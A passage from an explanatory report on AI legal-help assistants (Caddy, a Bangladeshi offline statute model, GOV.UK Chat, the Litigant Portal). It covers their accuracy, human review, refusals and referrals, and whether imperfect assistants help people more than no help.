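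The adviser sees only approved replies. According to *Introducing Caddy*, if the supervisor rejects a draft, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead. A question that Caddy can't answer therefore still reaches an experienced person while the adviser is helping the client.

UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that supervisors in early trials could pass on 80% of the drafts without changes. The other 20% needed a correction, an addition or a new answer. The 20% is not an error rate, because supervisors may have changed a draft only to make it clearer, or approved one that contained a mistake. A busy supervisor can easily miss that a well-written draft leaves out a benefit the client could claim. Citizens Advice could test how often supervisors miss mistakes by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many are caught.

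*Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (Newsio, 2025) reports that the average call fell from eight minutes to four during a months-long trial. Shorter calls would let the same advisers help more people, but they do not show that the advice improved. *Building Caddy* (SCVO, 2025) lists reducing the demands on supervisors as one of the tool's aims. This is plausible if supervisors previously had to look up the answers themselves, but if advisers used to answer most questions without help, review would add to the supervisors' work.

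The tool had reached six local Citizens Advice offices when the government team announced plans to pilot it in several departments.

### Bangladeshi law on a phone

An assistant for Bangladesh has far less material to draw on and no organisation behind it that could check its answers. Kamal, Zaman and colleagues built it at BRAC University in Dhaka and described it in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (September 2026). It runs on a phone without an internet connection, which keeps a user's questions private.

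Its collection contains the constitution and 1,083 acts from the government's website. The team removed repealed provisions and damaged records, then divided the text into 36,029 passages. Like BLAD, the larger dataset described earlier, it has no court decisions. It also lacks subordinate legislation, such as the detailed rules ministries make under an act. BLAD has about 1,280 acts not marked as repealed, so the phone version may be missing some acts still in force.

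A model small enough for a phone is usually a weak writer of legal answers, so the team trained one to imitate a larger model. First, an AI model wrote 14,514 questions about the statutes. A "teacher" model with nine billion parameters then answered them with the relevant passages in front of it. A "student" with two billion parameters learned from 9,429 of those answers, at first by copying the teacher's words. In the second stage, training minimised

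L = 0.6 L_CE + 0.4 τ² D_KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

L_CE is high when the student gives a low probability to the word the teacher chose. D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities for all the likely next words, p_S, are from the teacher's, p_T. The team set τ to 4, which gives less likely words more weight. If the teacher gave "may" and "shall" similar probabilities, the student could learn that from p_T but not from the finished answer.

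The team discarded about a third of the teacher model's answers, including any that contained phrases such as "does not provide". Those phrases often meant that the retrieved statutes didn't settle the question. The student model therefore had few examples of saying that its collection didn't contain the answer, which an assistant without case law often needs to do. The published tests don't measure how often it declines to answer.

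Those tests used 50 questions written by AI. A program compared each answer with the teacher's using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the number of words two texts share in the same order. The student scored 0.47 with access to the statutes and 0.11 without. Looking up the law helped more than training, which raised the small model's score from 0.23 to 0.47 when it had the statutes. But the score measures agreement with the teacher, so repeating the teacher's mistakes would not lower a student's score.

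One practising lawyer also rated the 50 answers on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.16 and no score below 3. These ratings are the best evidence that the answers were legally sound, but another lawyer might have disagreed. The answers also came from a fuller desktop version of the system, which rephrased each question and re-ranked the search results in ways the phone version can't.

An AI judge was much harsher and gave 35 of the 50 answers the lowest score for faithfulness. Kamal and colleagues rejected its ratings as unreliable, partly because 15 of the answers it marked down closely matched the teacher's. They may be right about the judge, but closely matching the teacher's answer does not prove an answer faithful to the statute.

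The system did somewhat worse on questions in Bangla, with a ROUGE-L score of 0.41, and answered them in English. Many of the people it was meant for could not read the answers. The team blames its training questions, which were almost all in English, and proposes collecting Bangla ones.

The team trained the system on a single consumer graphics card, and once installed, it costs nothing per question. It takes 15 to 40 seconds to answer on a Google Pixel 6, which cost $599 new in 2021, and would probably be slower on cheaper phones. The app is not in Google's app store, and installing it requires a computer and a USB cable, so for now it is a research prototype.

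### What a narrow collection, refusal, referral and review cost

A narrow collection is easy to search, but somebody has to keep it correct. If a filing deadline changes and nobody updates the page, every answer about the deadline will be wrong. The People's Law School has volunteer lawyers for this work, and Alaska's courts have staff, but a small legal aid office may have neither. The office can keep the work manageable by covering fewer subjects, but that leaves more people without help. AVA can't help an Alaskan going through a divorce, or a widow in Anchorage whose husband also owned a cabin in Washington State.

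An assistant that uses only official sources can still give wrong answers. GOV.UK Chat, a British government assistant for questions about subjects such as tax and visas, uses only official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which left about one answer in ten inaccurate.

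When an assistant declines a question, the person who asked still has the problem, so a refusal is most useful when it includes what is missing. "I only cover Alaska, and you need the court in the county where the cabin is" would help the widow far more than "I can't answer that." Court-run assistants in the United States also decline to give legal advice, meaning they can explain someone's options but not recommend one. A tenant deciding whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer may need such a recommendation.

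Referring people to a human adviser works only if one is available. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds American legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many other people earn slightly too much to qualify for legal aid. Referring everyone to legal aid would mostly lengthen the queue. An assistant could refer people selectively, for example when a hearing is less than a week away or the user mentions violence at home.

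Alaska's courts have prepared their staff for people who arrive with answers from other chatbots. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that the courts first tried to write public guidance sorting uses of AI into green, amber and red, but abandoned it because the same use could be harmless in one case and risky in another. They now train clerks, librarians and self-help staff to discuss AI drafts without endorsing the tools and to direct people to the court's own information. This training doesn't help people who file from home.

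Having someone review each answer before it goes out is the strongest of the four safeguards and the hardest to provide around the clock. Spending three minutes on each of Beagle+'s 15,000 conversations would take 750 hours over more than a year. A service might manage that many hours, but it would need a reviewer on duty whenever somebody asked a question. Caddy avoids this problem because it is used only while advisers are at work, so it can't help people who can't get through to an adviser or who need advice about an eviction notice late at night.

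### The Litigant Portal

The Free Law Project is building the Litigant Portal, which will guide self-represented litigants through one legal problem at a time and help them complete the court's forms. The portal does not need AI to work, because litigants can answer fixed questions by pressing buttons, but they can also use an AI assistant that draws on the same material, according to Frank (2026), in *A Summer of Site Visits*.

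The buttons are easier to test than free text. Court staff can follow every route through a set of fixed questions and check where it ends, but they can't try everything a person might type into a chatbot. However, someone has to foresee each situation. Arizona's traffic courts offer drivers three choices: pay the fine, contest the ticket or attend a driving course. Each has its own conditions and deadlines, and choosing one can rule out the others.

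Three court systems are developing the first versions: a municipal court in Columbus, Ohio, for evictions, Arizona's courts for traffic tickets, and North Dakota's for adult name changes. Frank, who leads the project, visited all three in the summer of 2026 and found problems that were not evident from the written rules. In Columbus, tenants did not know where to stand or when they could mention that the landlord hadn't dealt with mould. In Arizona, court staff replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the word used at drivers' hearings. They also added a route for people who had lost their ticket, which turned out to be common.

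Collections of statutes and judgments are unlikely to describe how a particular eviction court works, so a developer who wants to know has to ask. Collecting this information takes little work for one court but a great deal for thousands.

Courts must review all local legal content before it appears, and the system keeps a log of what the AI writes. It also refers people to legal aid at several points. The Free Law Project's *Request for Proposals* (2026) asked each court for about ten hours of staff time a month during development and a manager with authority to make decisions. Courts pay nothing during the pilot but will later have to cover hosting costs. The code is open, so a court could run the system itself. The Free Law Project says a $150,000 grant from Amazon Web Services, plus computing credits, supports the work.

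These terms are generous, but the courts with the fewest staff may still be unable to take part. People whose local court does not take part will have no portal.

The Free Law Project's *Litigant Portal* gave September 2026 as the target for the pilot. In early October, Frank still described the tool as under construction. No test of its accuracy or its effect on cases has appeared yet.

### Free case law for legal aid offices

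Legal aid lawyers need court decisions as well as plain-language guidance. In June 2026 the Free Law Project began offering nonprofit legal aid offices in the United States free CourtListener membership for their entire staff. Whiston (2026), in *Free Law Project Now Offers Free Group Memberships for Legal Services Organizations*, explains that the membership lets staff connect chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT to CourtListener's collection. The membership also includes alerts about new opinions from federal courts and the highest court in each state.

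Each person can make up to 75 requests an hour and 300 a day through the connection. Researching one question by running a search, then opening and checking several opinions, might take 15 requests, so a person could research 20 questions a day. These limits are probably high enough for a lawyer preparing a few cases, but they would not support a public chatbot. The Free Law Project's *Legal Services Organization Group Membership Help FAQs* also says the free membership is not meant for building tools.

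The free membership removes the price of a research subscription, but it does not add the decisions that CourtListener lacks. Offices outside the United States do not qualify.

### Is a flawed assistant better than no help?

Marz wanted AVA to meet a strict standard, telling NBC News that "we need to be 100% accurate", because a family that acts on a wrong answer about an estate could suffer serious harm. A standard of perfection can seem unreasonable, though, because many people who use these assistants would otherwise face a court alone and might miss a deadline.

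A hypothetical example illustrates the argument for accepting some errors. Of 100 tenants who must file a reply within seven days, 40 would do so without help. An assistant gives 90 of the 100 the right deadline and the other ten a later, wrong one. Everybody follows what it says, so 90 file on time. About four of the ten misinformed tenants are worse off because they would have filed on time without the assistant, but 54 others are better off because they would have missed the deadline.

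The result depends on what the tenants would have done without the assistant. If the court had put the deadline in large type on the first page of the eviction papers, perhaps 95 would have filed on time, and an assistant that was right 90% of the time would do harm. In Alaska, people who can use AVA can also read the pages its answers come from. Anyone with internet access can also ask a general chatbot, and the strongest ones now answer most questions well when the user names the place. A court therefore needs to show that its assistant is better than these alternatives.

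Wrong answers can also hurt people who never used the assistant. In 2024 reporters at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. City law forbids this. If a landlord had believed the chatbot, a family with a voucher could have lost a home, even if the landlord lost nothing. Nieman Lab reports that the city responded with disclaimers, including one against using the answers as legal advice. The reporters showed that the answers were wrong, but not that a landlord had acted on them.

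There is also little evidence of actual harm from the assistants in this section. AVA's invented law school and Beagle+'s mistake about car sales were discovered in testing or early use, and nobody appears to have documented a person who lost a case because of either tool. Such harm may be rare, but it may also be hard to trace, since people who miss a deadline seldom tell the court which website they relied on. The penalties for false citations described earlier are better documented, but they mostly involve tools that were not limited to a checked collection.

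Clear, confident answers may make people less likely to check them. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation raised this concern at a webinar that Butler describes. AVA's links to its sources should help, but the court system has not published how many users open them.

None of the published evaluations compares people who used one of these assistants with similar people who had no help. The People's Law School compared its assistant's answers with ideal answers from its lawyers, and Kamal and colleagues compared their assistant's answers with another model's. Caddy's early trial was randomised, but its reported results cover draft quality and call length, and the clients had a human adviser in any case.

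In a study published in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak randomly offered some people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts free representation by Harvard law students. The offer made no detectable difference to how often people won, and it delayed their cases. Many people in the comparison group found a representative elsewhere, which may explain the result. The study still gives reason not to assume that extra help improves outcomes.

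The Columbus court could run a similar test of the Litigant Portal. It could randomly assign tenants to receive a link to either the portal or its existing self-help page with their eviction papers. The court's records would show who came to the hearing, who raised a defence and who was evicted. To find out whether the AI adds anything, the court could also give some portal users a version with only the buttons.
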